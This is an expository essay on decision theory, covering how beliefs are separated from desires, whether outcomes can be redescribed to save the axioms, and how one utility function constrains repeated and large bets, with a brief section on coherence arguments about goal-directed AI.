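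Suppose heads has probability 0.6 and value 2, and tails has probability 0.4 and value −3. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 1, the probability of heads rises to 0.72 and its value falls to about 1.67. The probability of tails falls to 0.28 and its value falls to about −4.29. The transformed agent considers the good news more likely but is less pleased by it, and considers the bad news less likely but is more upset by it.

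If c is 0, the transformation leaves probabilities alone and only changes the scale and zero point of the values. In the example, c can be 0.1 only if every proposition has a value above −10, because a proposition with a value of −10 or less would get a zero or negative probability. A negative c would require an upper limit on value. If values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the ambiguity disappears.

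Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this remedy artificial because it restricts the numbers that represent preferences instead of the preferences themselves. It also conflicts with the remedy for Menger's games, which puts a ceiling on utility. Within Jeffrey's theory, an agent that adopts the ceiling gives up the condition that would have separated its beliefs from its desires.

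Joyce offers another solution. He adds a ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, and requires this ranking to fit the agent's preferences. This makes the probabilities unique again but, as Mongin and Baccelli point out, it abandons the traditional aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce is happy to abandon that aim because he thinks the laws of rational belief don't rest on the laws of rational desire.

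### Stipulation, accuracy and testimony

The simplest way to get a unique probability is to stipulate that utility doesn't depend on states. A constructivist can treat this as a harmless convention, like the choice of a zero point for utility. In the currency case, we could choose either dollars or yen as the standard and still describe the agent's preferences correctly.

The convention is more likely to mislead us if we treat the resulting number as what the agent believes. Aumann's husband doesn't think his wife has five chances in six, even though the convention that money keeps its value gives that figure. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, doubt that state-independent utilities correctly describe people in general, but such utilities may still describe some people in some situations. In the coin game, for example, hardly anyone cares about heads for its own sake.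 Provided we also take account of the agent's other bets, it is much more plausible that the agent values money the same either way than that they have a special attachment to heads.

Accuracy is another reason to prefer one description to another. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who forecasts 0.6 at every toss has an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for someone who forecasts 0.5. The person who thinks the coin is fair has a less accurate belief, even if their odd values lead them to make the same bets as the other person.

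But we can't find out what someone believes by paying for accurate forecasts. Suppose two people forecast the probability that a coin will land heads, and we fine each in proportion to the squared error. One believes the probability is 0.6 and values every dollar equally. The other believes it is 0.5 but values a dollar one and a half times as much after heads as after tails. Both will forecast 0.6, because a payment for accuracy is another bet. To tell them apart, we have to rely on what they say when nothing is at stake, or they have to rely on introspection.

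Separating probabilities from utilities is useful for communication, even if introspection is unreliable. Suppose the person who thinks the coin is fair tells a colleague so. If the colleague has logarithmic utility and no attachment to heads, they will stake nothing, whereas a report of 0.6 would have led them to stake 20%. People who want different things can share information only if they keep their desires out of the probabilities they report.

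The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that testimony could fully settle what someone believes. Mongin explains that, for Davidson, an observer who uses a person's words as evidence must also interpret them, which requires further assumptions about the person's beliefs and desires. Mongin thinks decision theory can do better than Davidson allowed, partly through later theories that permit state-dependent utility. Testimony can also be useful without being conclusive. If the husband says that his wife's chances are even and that he couldn't enjoy the money without her, his choice of bet makes sense, and we have little reason to insist that he thinks her chances are five in six.

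Meacham and Weisberg argue that beliefs are connected to emotions, memory and perception as well as to preferences, so it would be arbitrary to define them by their connection to preferences alone. In their example, Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow keeps his own preferences. A representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, because it uses only his preferences.

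Their argument suggests that the husband's fear before the operation is also evidence, though imperfect, of what he believes. In their own example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

### Realism about degrees of belief

Realists about degrees of belief think that probabilities measure a person's confidence, and that this confidence exists apart from the person's preferences and helps to explain those preferences. Realists must also say which features of the numbers describe that confidence.

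Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that someone who maximises expected utility can also be described as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In his example, a probability p becomes a degree of belief of 9p + 1. For the coin, belief in heads is 6.4 and belief in tails is 4.6. For each outcome, the agent multiplies the utility by the new degree of belief and then subtracts the utility. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, the total is nine times the original expected utility, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

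Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities isn't the same as having them. The theorems therefore can't show by themselves that a rational agent's beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Someone who wants to draw that conclusion must understand degrees of belief in an anti-realist or purely qualitative way, or bring in other considerations, such as simplicity.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* answers that some of these rival descriptions differ only in notation. We usually measure length so that the lengths of two rods add up when we lay them end to end. If we instead replaced every length with 10 raised to that power, the numbers would multiply. The rods would be the same, but we would have to rewrite any physical law that involves length. Zynda's numbers likewise describe the same confidence in another notation, which requires a new formula for combining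 confidence with utility. Elliott calls this view structural realism.

The table applies several of the paper's redescriptions to the coin. All of them preserve the agent's preferences.

| Belief in heads | Belief in tails | Other change needed | Same psychology, according to structural realism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | None | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | None | Yes |
| 6.4 | 4.6 | Subtract each outcome's utility once | Yes |
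| 3.98 | 2.51 | Multiply terms instead of adding them | Yes |
| 0.775 | 0.632 | Add the risk function r(x) = x² | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Value money at 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails | No |

On this view, two descriptions express the same psychology if fixed rules convert every old degree of belief into a new one and every old utility into a new one, and beliefs and utilities can still vary independently. The last row fails this test because the linear utility of $100 becomes 120 after heads and 80 after tails, and no rule that uses only the old utility can give both values. The fifth row adds a separate attitude to risk, like the one in Buchak's theory, so it either describes a different agent or gives a more detailed account of how the agent's beliefs work.

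This gives the realist a good reason to treat the swap between beliefs and desires as a change of psychology, and Zynda's example as only a change of notation. But it doesn't determine which psychology an agent has. Aumann's husband and someone who is five-sixths confident in the operation may bet identically, and the criterion establishes only that their psychologies differ.

In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott adds some of the missing information by giving the agent a confidence ranking of events as well as a preference ranking of acts. A confidence ranking alone doesn't always determine the probabilities. For example, probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 for three states put every event in the same order as probabilities of 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Preferences can distinguish the two sets, because one unit of utility in the most likely state is worth as much as three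 units in the least likely state under the first set, and four under the second.

Elliott's theorem therefore uses both the agent's preference ranking and its confidence ranking to fix its probabilities. One of its axioms says that an agent prefers to stake a prize on one event rather than another exactly when it is more confident of that event. Aumann's husband violates this axiom, because he is equally confident of his wife's survival and of heads but prefers to bet on her survival. The theorem doesn't apply to him, but a confidence ranking shows why his bets are misleading. We could ask him, with no prize attached, which events on a spinner he considers as likely as her survival, and find his probability from his answer instead of his bet.

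### Probability as a degree of caring

Wei Dai has suggested, more radically, that all possible worlds are real and that a probability measures how much an agent cares about each of them. Demski has explored a related idea using the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation. He pictures each proposition as an arrow, with its probability along one axis and its probability multiplied by its value along the other. The arrow's slope is the proposition's value. The transformation redraws the axes without changing the order of the slopes, so the preferences give no reason to favour one pair of axes over another.

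If probability is a degree of caring, Anna and Ben have the same attitudes, and we have divided the weight they give each possibility between belief and desire in different ways. The agents with 10% stakes at the start still differ, because they disagree about other bets. This interpretation also makes sense of learning from evidence. When the first toss lands heads, the agent can stop considering worlds in which it landed tails, since its later choices no longer affect them. Its relative concern for the remaining worlds stays the same, as the ordinary rule for updating probabilities requires.

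If probabilities only express how much an agent cares about each outcome, it is harder to explain why an agent that knows a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads should care about heads and tails in the ratio 60 to 40. Someone who ignored the possibility of tails would ordinarily be overconfident, and a few tosses would show it. Under this interpretation, that person has made no mistake about the coin and merely cares very little about what happens after tails. The interpretation therefore needs a separate reason for matching concern to known chances. Otherwise, we could explain the match by the aim of having accurate beliefs.

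Meacham and Weisberg criticize defining belief as whatever remains of preference after we subtract desire, and their criticism also applies here. If we start with preferences alone and split them into two numbers, we need some further reason to call one of the numbers a probability. A defender of the caring interpretation can accept this and adopt the anti-realist position that Zynda allows. A structural realist can agree that agents care more about some possibilities than others, but count this caring as part of their state-dependent utility, separate from their confidence.

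These views have different implications for what an agent may do when it dislikes the all-in strategy. A realist would call it wishful thinking to lower the probability of heads because 0.6 leads to an unpleasant conclusion, although the agent may lower it given evidence that the coin is less biased. If probabilities measure how much the agent cares about each possibility, lowering one without such evidence changes what the agent wants, so Nesov's objection to adjusting a utility function also applies to adjusting a prior.

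## Whether every strategy fits some utility function

An agent that may revise both its utilities and its description of the outcomes seems able to justify any strategy by finding a utility function that ranks it highest. If the agent can always find one, the instruction to maximise expected utility rules out no strategy, and revising a utility function to fit a strategy is pointless.

When outcomes are amounts of money, some strategies, such as Allais's two choices, fit no utility function. Whether every strategy fits one therefore depends on what may count as an outcome.

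### Utility for whole histories

In the coin game, we have treated the agent's final wealth as the outcome. Suppose we use the complete history of the game instead, including every stake and every toss. Now take a pointless strategy, such as staking $7 at each odd-numbered toss and nothing at the others. For each of the 1,024 sequences of heads and tails, there is exactly one history in which the agent follows this strategy. We give those 1,024 histories a utility of 1 and all other histories a utility of 0. The expected utility of the strategy is then

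Σ p(sequence) × 1 = 1.

No strategy can have an expected utility above 1, so this one is optimal, and any departure from it lowers the expected utility. For example, if the agent stakes $8 instead of $7 at the third toss whenever the first toss lands tails, it follows the strategy only in sequences that begin with heads, and its expected utility falls to 0.6.

The same construction works for the all-in strategy, the 20% strategy and every other rule for playing the game, whatever the agent believes about the coin. But it can't help the agent choose a strategy, because we have to know the strategy before we can write down the function. An agent with this function also doesn't care about money, so it is equally satisfied with the $135 it has after winning all five bets and the $65 it has after losing all five.

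Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits the theory in this way and thinks it should. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave like that, and the behaviour is then a good way to achieve its goal.

One odd exception concerns desires, not strategies. Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* describes someone who likes apples but has a stronger desire not to maximise expected utility. This person must choose between an apple and a banana. If only the apple maximises expected utility, choosing it frustrates the stronger desire, so the banana is better. If only the banana does, the apple satisfies both desires and is better. If they tie, either choice frustrates the stronger desire, but the person still likes apples, so the apple is better. Each case leads to a contradiction, so at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility. This person's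 desire doesn't fit the theory, although either choice would fit some other desire.

### Redescribing the outcomes

The history function is an extreme case of redescription, which means describing outcomes in more detail so that choices that seemed to break an axiom no longer do. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two much more natural cases from Amartya Sen.

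A guest offered a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but takes the medium one when a large slice is also available. No ranking of the three slices explains both choices, because the first puts small above medium and the second reverses that order. The choices also violate the contraction property, which says that an agent that chooses an option from a set must still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

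The obvious explanation is that the guest is too polite to take the largest slice. Taking a medium slice and leaving a larger one is a different outcome from taking a medium slice that is the largest on the plate. If we count these as separate outcomes, a single ranking explains both choices.

In Sen's other example, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away, but stays away if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer changes what the guest knows about the home, so tea there is no longer the same outcome.

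Redescription also works on Allais's choices, where people commonly take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Anyone who loses the gamble in the first choice ends up with nothing after passing up a certain fortune, which is arguably worse than simply ending up with nothing. Let this outcome have a utility of −k, and give $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The expected utility of the gamble is then

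0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.01k = 1.09 − 0.01k.

If k is above 9, this is less than 1, the utility of the certain million. The second choice doesn't include a certain fortune, so the riskier option still has the higher expected utility there. Both common choices now maximise expected utility.

The new outcome also commits the agent to other choices. Suppose we offer the agent either a certain $1 million or a gamble with a chance p of $5 million and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better only if 2p − (1 − p)k is above 1, so when k is above 9, p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold is never lower than this, whatever utility above 1 we give to $5 million. Regret therefore can't explain the Allais choices of someone who would give up a certain $1 million for a 90% chance of $5 million.

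That person could still avoid the charge of inconsistency by claiming that losing at odds of 99 to 1 brings a different regret from losing at odds of 9 to 1. The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, with such flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

### Limits on redescription

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) explains the difficulty with an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular but make sense. We can remove the circularity by treating staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice as different outcomes.

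Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of feelings he has about each pairing. We can remove this circle too, by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different options. We could remove any circle this way, so if we allow such distinctions without restriction, no preferences would violate transitivity.

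Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. We can get the same result by allowing any distinction but adding rational requirements of indifference, which forbid preferences between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Maurice then passes if cowardice really makes staying at home worse. Herb presumably fails, and so does the agent with the history function, unless there is some reason to care about staking $7 at odd-numbered tosses.

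Broome uses this remedy against moderate followers of Hume, who think that rationality can rule out combinations of preferences but never a single preference. Requirements of indifference rule out single preferences, so these Humeans can't accept such requirements. Broome argues that without these requirements, the Humeans' own requirements of consistency rule out no pattern of choices.

It is hard to say which differences should count. Filipović changes the example so that if Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to visit any. Broome needs a further theory of which feelings can justify a preference before he can decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome different. Baccelli and Mongin add that "rational" in Broome's rule is ambiguous. It could mean only that the preference coheres with the agent's other attitudes, or that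 those attitudes are themselves reasonable. Most decision theory is about coherence, and coherence alone does not exclude Herb if he really cares about the pairings.

Humeans object that Broome's rule restricts what people can rationally want. Schwarz imagines someone who prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference. They choose x whenever they can and would pay to get it. Under Broome's rule their utility function can't distinguish x from y, so paying for x counts as a failure to maximise expected utility. Schwarz thinks any fault lies in the desire, since the person is acting exactly as the desire requires. He therefore rejects any substantial limit on redescribing outcomes.

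Under the limit James Dreier sets in *Rational preference* (1996), two outcomes are different if the agent actually prefers one to the other. It isn't enough that somebody could have had such a preference, because an observer's excuse doesn't make inconsistent choices consistent. We can check for such a preference by asking about choices that nobody could offer. For example, Maurice should prefer staying at home with no cowardice involved to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative, but he can imagine it. If he would still choose the mountains, cowardice doesn't explain his circular preferences.

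Philip Pettit proposes separating outcomes only when they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much, because those properties are the agent's reasons for its preferences, so Pettit's rule and Dreier's should lead to the same descriptions. They favour Dreier's rule, but point out that it can be hard to apply. For example, someone making Allais's choices may know that they fear regret without knowing whether they think of winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it as different outcomes.

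Filipović thinks Dreier's rule is too weak because Herb would pass it if he also had the imaginary preferences it requires. More generally, he argues that limits based on the agent's interests allow too much, while limits that override those interests need a separate theory of what is worth wanting. He suggests giving up redescription and accepting that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others.

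But the description of Herb doesn't settle whether he wants only a high return or also cares about the pairings themselves. If he wants only a high return, the pairings can't matter to him, because the return on Fiat shares is the same whichever company he compares it with. His circular preferences then show that his reasoning has gone wrong, and he would reveal the mistake if he answered Dreier's question honestly. If he also cares about the pairings, he has a strange desire and his choices serve it. A Humean can accept both conclusions without calling any desire irrational.

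Under Dreier's test, an observer who sees only what someone does can no longer show that the person is inconsistent. This limitation matters to an economist studying shoppers, but much less to an agent examining its own reluctance to go all in, because the agent can ask itself whether it cares about anything besides its final wealth.

### Baccelli and Mongin's test

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules for separating outcomes do not address the main faults of redescription. One of their three charges is that redescription saves the axiom trivially, by making it inapplicable to the case. When the two medium slices count as different options, the guest's smaller set of options is not part of the larger set, so the contraction property does not constrain the guest's choices. A successful defence would instead show that the axiom, together with one of the puzzling choices, implies the other.

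Critics also object that redescriptions are often incomplete. The usual treatment of Allais's choices adds regret only for people who take the gamble and draw ticket 1. But someone who takes the certain $1 million and draws one of tickets 2 to 11 has missed $5 million, and could regret that too. Whether regret favours the safe option depends on how the two regrets compare.

They also complain that redescriptions are isolated from the rest of decision theory, which already has worked-out theories of regret, disappointment and social norms. They propose rebuilding the redescription with those theories to see whether it still protects the axiom, a test they call theoretical expansion.

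Sen's examples do fairly well. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura (2009) developed a theory of choice in which a norm forbids some of the options in each set. In the cake example, politeness forbids the largest slice. Baccelli and Mongin restate the contraction property so that it applies only to permissible options. The guest satisfies this version, but only trivially, because the medium slice is not permissible when it is the largest. An earlier theory by Bossert treats "going for tea" as a set of possible outcomes, one in a home with cocaine and one without. It explains the tea example systematically, but it also satisfies the property only trivially.

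We can avoid the charge of triviality in the cake example by describing the slices only by rank. The guest then chooses the second-largest slice when the smallest, second-largest and largest are available, and chooses it again when only the second-largest and largest are available. The contraction property applies here, and the guest's choices satisfy it. But this description implies that a crumb is as good as half a cake if each is the second-largest slice on offer. Baccelli and Mongin consider the approach too specialised to explain how norms affect choice in general.

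In the Allais problem, a theory of regret compares the results of two options ticket by ticket. Suppose the agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and going from $1 million to $5 million adds less utility than going from nothing to $1 million. In the first choice, the agent takes the certain million. In the second, the regrets on every ticket are the same as before, so the agent takes the 11% chance of $1 million. This theory satisfies the sure-thing principle but doesn't produce the common choices.

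Disappointment is different, because it depends on what the same option would have paid on other tickets. Baccelli and Mongin say that a theory of disappointment reproduces Allais's choices if the agent judges each option by its worst result. With their figures, however, an agent following that rule would choose the safer option both times, since losing an 11% chance of $1 million is less disappointing than losing a 10% chance of $5 million. Averaging the results works better if we first reduce the utility of each by any shortfall from the option's expected utility. Using utilities of 0, 1 and 2 again, the certain million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.999, while in the second choice the riskier option is worth 0.020 and the safer one 0.012.

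This produces the common choices but violates the sure-thing principle, because the disappointment of drawing ticket 1 depends on what tickets 12 to 100 would have paid. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the expanded theory can keep the principle or reproduce the common choices, but not both.

A defender of redescription can reply that they test the principle on amounts of money, where nobody claimed that it would hold. Schwarz similarly denies that material goods are the natural description of outcomes and everything else a redescription. He also thinks theories of regret or disappointment are too narrow for his purposes, because each lets an agent care about only a few extra things. This answers the charge of isolation if the aim is a general account of how goals and beliefs should guide action. The charge of triviality remains, because a disappointed gambler still can't use the sure-thing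 principle to decide how to choose in Allais's second case.

Redescription works best on an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In a simplified version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also win if the ball drawn is yellow, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. They also imply that red is both more and less likely than black.

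We can redescribe the urn by numbering the balls. Ball 1 is red, and balls 2 and 3 can each be black or yellow, so there are four possible urns. This separates uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. If each ball is equally likely to come out, the chances of winning are as follows.

| Bet | Black, black | Black, yellow | Yellow, black | Yellow, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
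| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the agent thinks the four compositions equally likely and averages each bet's chances of winning, it is indifferent between the bets in each pair. If it instead takes the square root of each chance before averaging, it penalises bets whose chances vary across compositions. It then prefers red to black (0.58 to 0.49) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (0.82 to 0.80), which are Ellsberg's preferences.

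Theories of this type, called second-order expected utility, apply the sure-thing principle separately to each kind of uncertainty, and the principle restricts preferences for both kinds. Baccelli and Mongin consider this by far the best of their cases. But they stress that the improvement came from redescribing the states, not the monetary outcomes, and that the resulting rule departs slightly from expected utility. The departure disappears if we count a one-third chance of $100 as an outcome and treat the square root of that chance as its utility, much as Pettigrew did with Buchak's theory. So even here, the agent can say either that it has changed the rule or that it cares about chances.

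### The same argument about artificial agents

A common argument about advanced AI holds that a capable system will avoid strategies that do worse by its own standards, so it will maximise expected utility and pursue goals in the world. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses the history function to object that every behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that nobody would call pursuing a goal. A robot that only twitches may be maximising a utility function that ranks a history of twitching highest. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls this objection technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that coherence creates pressure towards goals even though it doesn't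 logically require them. Training may supply the missing premise, because a developer who rewards a system for its results will tend to weed out preferences for twitching or going in circles. The conclusion that the system will pursue goals then depends on the training as well as the axioms.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result in 2018 about inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who loses at chess could be a poor player who wants to win or a perfect player who wants to lose. In general, the same behaviour fits perfect rationality with one set of goals, perfect irrationality with the opposite goals, or habits that serve no goal. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because these three explanations take hardly more information to describe than the behaviour itself. An observer needs some assumption about how people make mistakes,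 like the one Kőszegi and Rabin make about gamblers.

### What the agent has to hold fixed

Consistency requirements compare one choice with another, so they can rule something out only if the same outcomes appear in more than one choice. An agent that wants to test its utility function must therefore decide which differences between outcomes it cares about before it looks at the disputed strategy. It must also give each outcome the same utility wherever it appears, and it must not adjust its probabilities to make the strategy fit.

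Suppose an agent that claims to have linear utility refuses to bet everything, and says that it can't bear going broke through its own choice. It adds "broke by my own bet" to its list of outcomes, with a very low utility. The agent should then be willing to stake all but one cent at every toss. It can never go broke this way, and its expected final wealth is still about $619, but it has a 99.4% chance of finishing with one cent.

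If it also refuses this strategy, fear of going broke was not its reason. It could extend the new outcome to having less than $1, then less than $10, with a smaller penalty each time. By then it would be describing a curved utility function for money.

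## What one utility function implies for other stakes and repeated bets

An agent that chooses a utility function to fit its stakes in the coin game also determines how it should choose in other bets. If it cares only about final wealth and its utility function is u, it must prefer option A to option B exactly when the expected value of u is higher under A. This holds for a $10 bet and a $10 million bet, and for one toss and a thousand. The agent may change the scale and zero point of u, but it can't use one utility function for coin tosses and another for insurance.

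A single utility function can still make an agent timid with $100 and bold with $1 million. But a function that fits one decision well may imply choices in other decisions that the agent likes no better than the all-in strategy.

### What a 10% stake commits the agent to

The agent that stakes 10% at every toss because its utility is −1/w must also refuse some bets with unlimited prizes. Suppose it has $100 and is offered an even chance of losing $50 or winning a prize. Its utility is now −0.01. Losing would lower this to −0.02, and winning could only raise it close to 0, so the bet's expected utility is below −0.01 however large the prize.

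The table shows the prize that would make an agent with $100 indifferent to an even-chance gamble, for several possible losses.

| Possible loss | Prize needed, utility ln w | Prize needed, utility −1/w |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $11.11 | $12.50 |
| $20 | $25 | $33.33 |
| $40 | $66.67 | $200 |
| $49 | $96.08 | $2,450 |
| $50 | $100 | No prize is enough |
| $90 | $900 | No prize is enough |

The two functions hardly differ for a $10 loss, the size of bet that led the agent to choose −1/w, but they differ greatly for a $50 loss. Someone with $1 million and utility −1/w must turn down a fair coin toss to either lose $500,000 or win $1 trillion.

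The agent can avoid this by giving its utility curve a different shape at higher wealth. If it stakes 10% at all ten tosses, its wealth stays between about $35 and $259, so those stakes are evidence of its utility only within that range. Suppose its utility follows −1/w up to $259 and then rises logarithmically, with no kink at the join. It should still stake 10% throughout the game, but should now risk $50 on a fair coin for any prize above about $605.

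On the repaired curve, an agent with $400 is in the logarithmic part, so it should stake 20% on a single toss of the original coin. If it would rather stake 10%, it has to extend the −1/w part to higher levels of wealth and refuse more of the bets in the table. No curve would have it stake 10% at every level of wealth and also be willing to risk half its money for a large enough prize.

### From repeated bets to a single bet

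The utility function must also stay the same however many bets the agent makes. By backward induction, an agent with linear utility should bet everything on each of ten tosses, just as it should on a single toss. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* starts from repeated bets instead. Demski argues that if someone doesn't want to maximise expected money over repeated bets, they must not want to maximise it in a single bet either, because final wealth is the outcome in both cases and one function has to cover both.

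Demski was answering a post by SimonM, *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, which attributes the appeal of Kelly betting to repetition. SimonM uses Peters's gamble, in which a player who stakes everything each round loses money in a typical sequence, and points out that a player who stakes only 10% each round grows their money slowly instead. SimonM accepts that Kelly betting maximises logarithmic utility but has "no (real) sense" of having a particular utility function, and is more sure of wanting to act in ways that can be repeated without risking ruin.

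Demski agrees that imagining a long series of bets can help someone discover their utility function, even if that function applies equally to a single bet. But he doesn't think the typical sequence should decide the matter. Suppose that a fair coin triples the stake on heads and takes it on tails, and that a player with $100 always stakes half their money. Heads then doubles the player's money and tails halves it, so 50 heads in 100 tosses leave the player with $100. The player ends with $400 after 51 heads and $25 after 49, and the average of those two amounts is $212.50. The proportion of heads is nearly the same in all three cases, but the amounts of money are very different.

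Demski's inference depends on utility being linear. An agent with a different utility function can consistently bet everything on a single toss but less on the first of several. Suppose someone has $100, needs $200 by tonight, and cares about nothing else. If the coin with a 60% chance of heads will be tossed only once, they should stake all $100 on heads. If it will be tossed three times, they should start with $50. If they win the first toss, they can stake another $50 and still have a chance to recover from a loss. If they lose it, they can try to double their remaining $50 twice. This strategy gives them a 64.8% chance of reaching $200, compared with 60% if they stake everything on the first toss.

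What changes here is the value of money partway through the game. Mossin called the function that measures this value a derived utility function, and named utility functions myopic if later bets leave their shape unchanged. Logarithmic and power functions are myopic when returns are proportional to stakes. Under utility −1/w, for example, the best 10% stake multiplies w by 1.1 or 0.9. The expected value of 1/w after the toss is therefore

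(0.6/1.1 + 0.4/0.9) × 1/w, or about 0.99/w.

A toss still to come shrinks every utility by about 1%, which doesn't change the ranking of stakes at the toss before it.

Demski had expected that, over enough bets, the derived utility of almost any cautious agent would come to resemble a logarithm. That would have been a strong argument for Kelly's rule, because even agents without logarithmic utility would have had reason to follow it. Mossin's result shows that this convergence doesn't happen in general. With a thousand tosses ahead, an agent with utility −1/w still stakes 10% on the first and one with utility √w still stakes 38%, so neither moves closer to Kelly's 20%.

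### Samuelson's colleague

Mossin's investor can adjust each bet to current wealth, but the economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), considered a series of bets of fixed size. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a coin toss in which they could choose the side, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One declined because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets.

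The colleague's reason was the law of large numbers. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson replied that someone who maximises expected utility can't consider only the probability of winning. The worst result is now a loss of $10,000, and large losses still affect expected utility even though they are very improbable.

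Samuelson proved that if someone would refuse a bet at every level of wealth in some range, then no series of such independent bets can be better for them than not betting, as long as their wealth stays within that range. The proof starts from the last bet. However much money the colleague has after 99 tosses, the 100th bet would by assumption lower his expected utility, so a contract for 100 bets is worse for him than a contract for 99. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none.

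The argument compares whole contracts, so it holds even if the colleague can't stop partway through. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* adds the example of a casino, which would not turn down a single $100 bet if it was willing to take a hundred of them.

But the proof does require him to refuse the bet at every level of wealth he might have before a toss, from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. An agent with logarithmic utility doesn't satisfy this condition. It accepts the bet when

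(w + 200)(w − 100) > w²,

which is true whenever its wealth is above $200. With $190, it should refuse a single bet, which is as good for it as having about $187 for certain. If it may bet again after a win, however, the offer is worth about $193 and it should accept. A win would leave it with $390, and at that level of wealth it wants the second bet.

This agent still wouldn't want the colleague's contract, because it can't risk losing more than it has. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series may be worth taking even if the first bet isn't, provided the bets become acceptable at higher wealth and the penalty for losses at lower wealth isn't infinite. The colleague's explanation suggests how he could meet both conditions. Suppose each dollar below his present wealth matters 2.5 times as much to him as each dollar above it. One bet then has an expected utility of (200 − 250)/2, or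 −25, while a hundred have an expected utility of almost 5,000, because he rarely ends up behind.

We can test this explanation by giving the colleague $40. If the corner in his utility function stays where it was, the single bet would leave him either $240 above the corner or $60 below it. Its average utility is 45, compared with 40 for keeping the gift without betting, so he should accept. Samuelson considered such a corner but dismissed it as a quibble, because a small gift would move someone away from it. If the colleague would still refuse the single bet after receiving the $40, and after any other gain or loss the series could bring, he can't consistently want the hundred bets.

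His other answers don't fit a simple wish to be more likely ahead than behind. He told Samuelson that he would refuse a series of two bets, although his chance of losing money would be only one in four.

Samuelson thought that the colleague really wanted to divide the risk, not add to it. A hundred bets to win $2 or lose $1 have an expected gain of $50, the same as the original bet, and the same small chance of a loss as the hundred large bets. The most he could lose is $100. An insurance company likewise makes its owners safer by spreading the risk of the same ships over more owners. If it insures more ships without adding owners, it increases the most it can lose. Anyone whose utility function has no corner should accept a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

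### From small refusals to large ones

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin drew a much more awkward conclusion from the fact that a utility curve is nearly straight over short stretches. Suppose someone maximises the expected utility of final wealth and never values an extra dollar more when they are richer. If they would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whatever their wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

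To see why, let the first $100 that the person could lose be worth one unit of utility. Since they refuse the bet, gaining $110 adds at most one unit. Suppose they now have that extra $110. They would still refuse the bet, so another $110 adds at most as much as losing $100 would take away. That $100 is the upper part of the $110 they have just gained, where each dollar is worth no more than in the lower part. It is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a unit. Each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before it, so all possible gains together are worth at most

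1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

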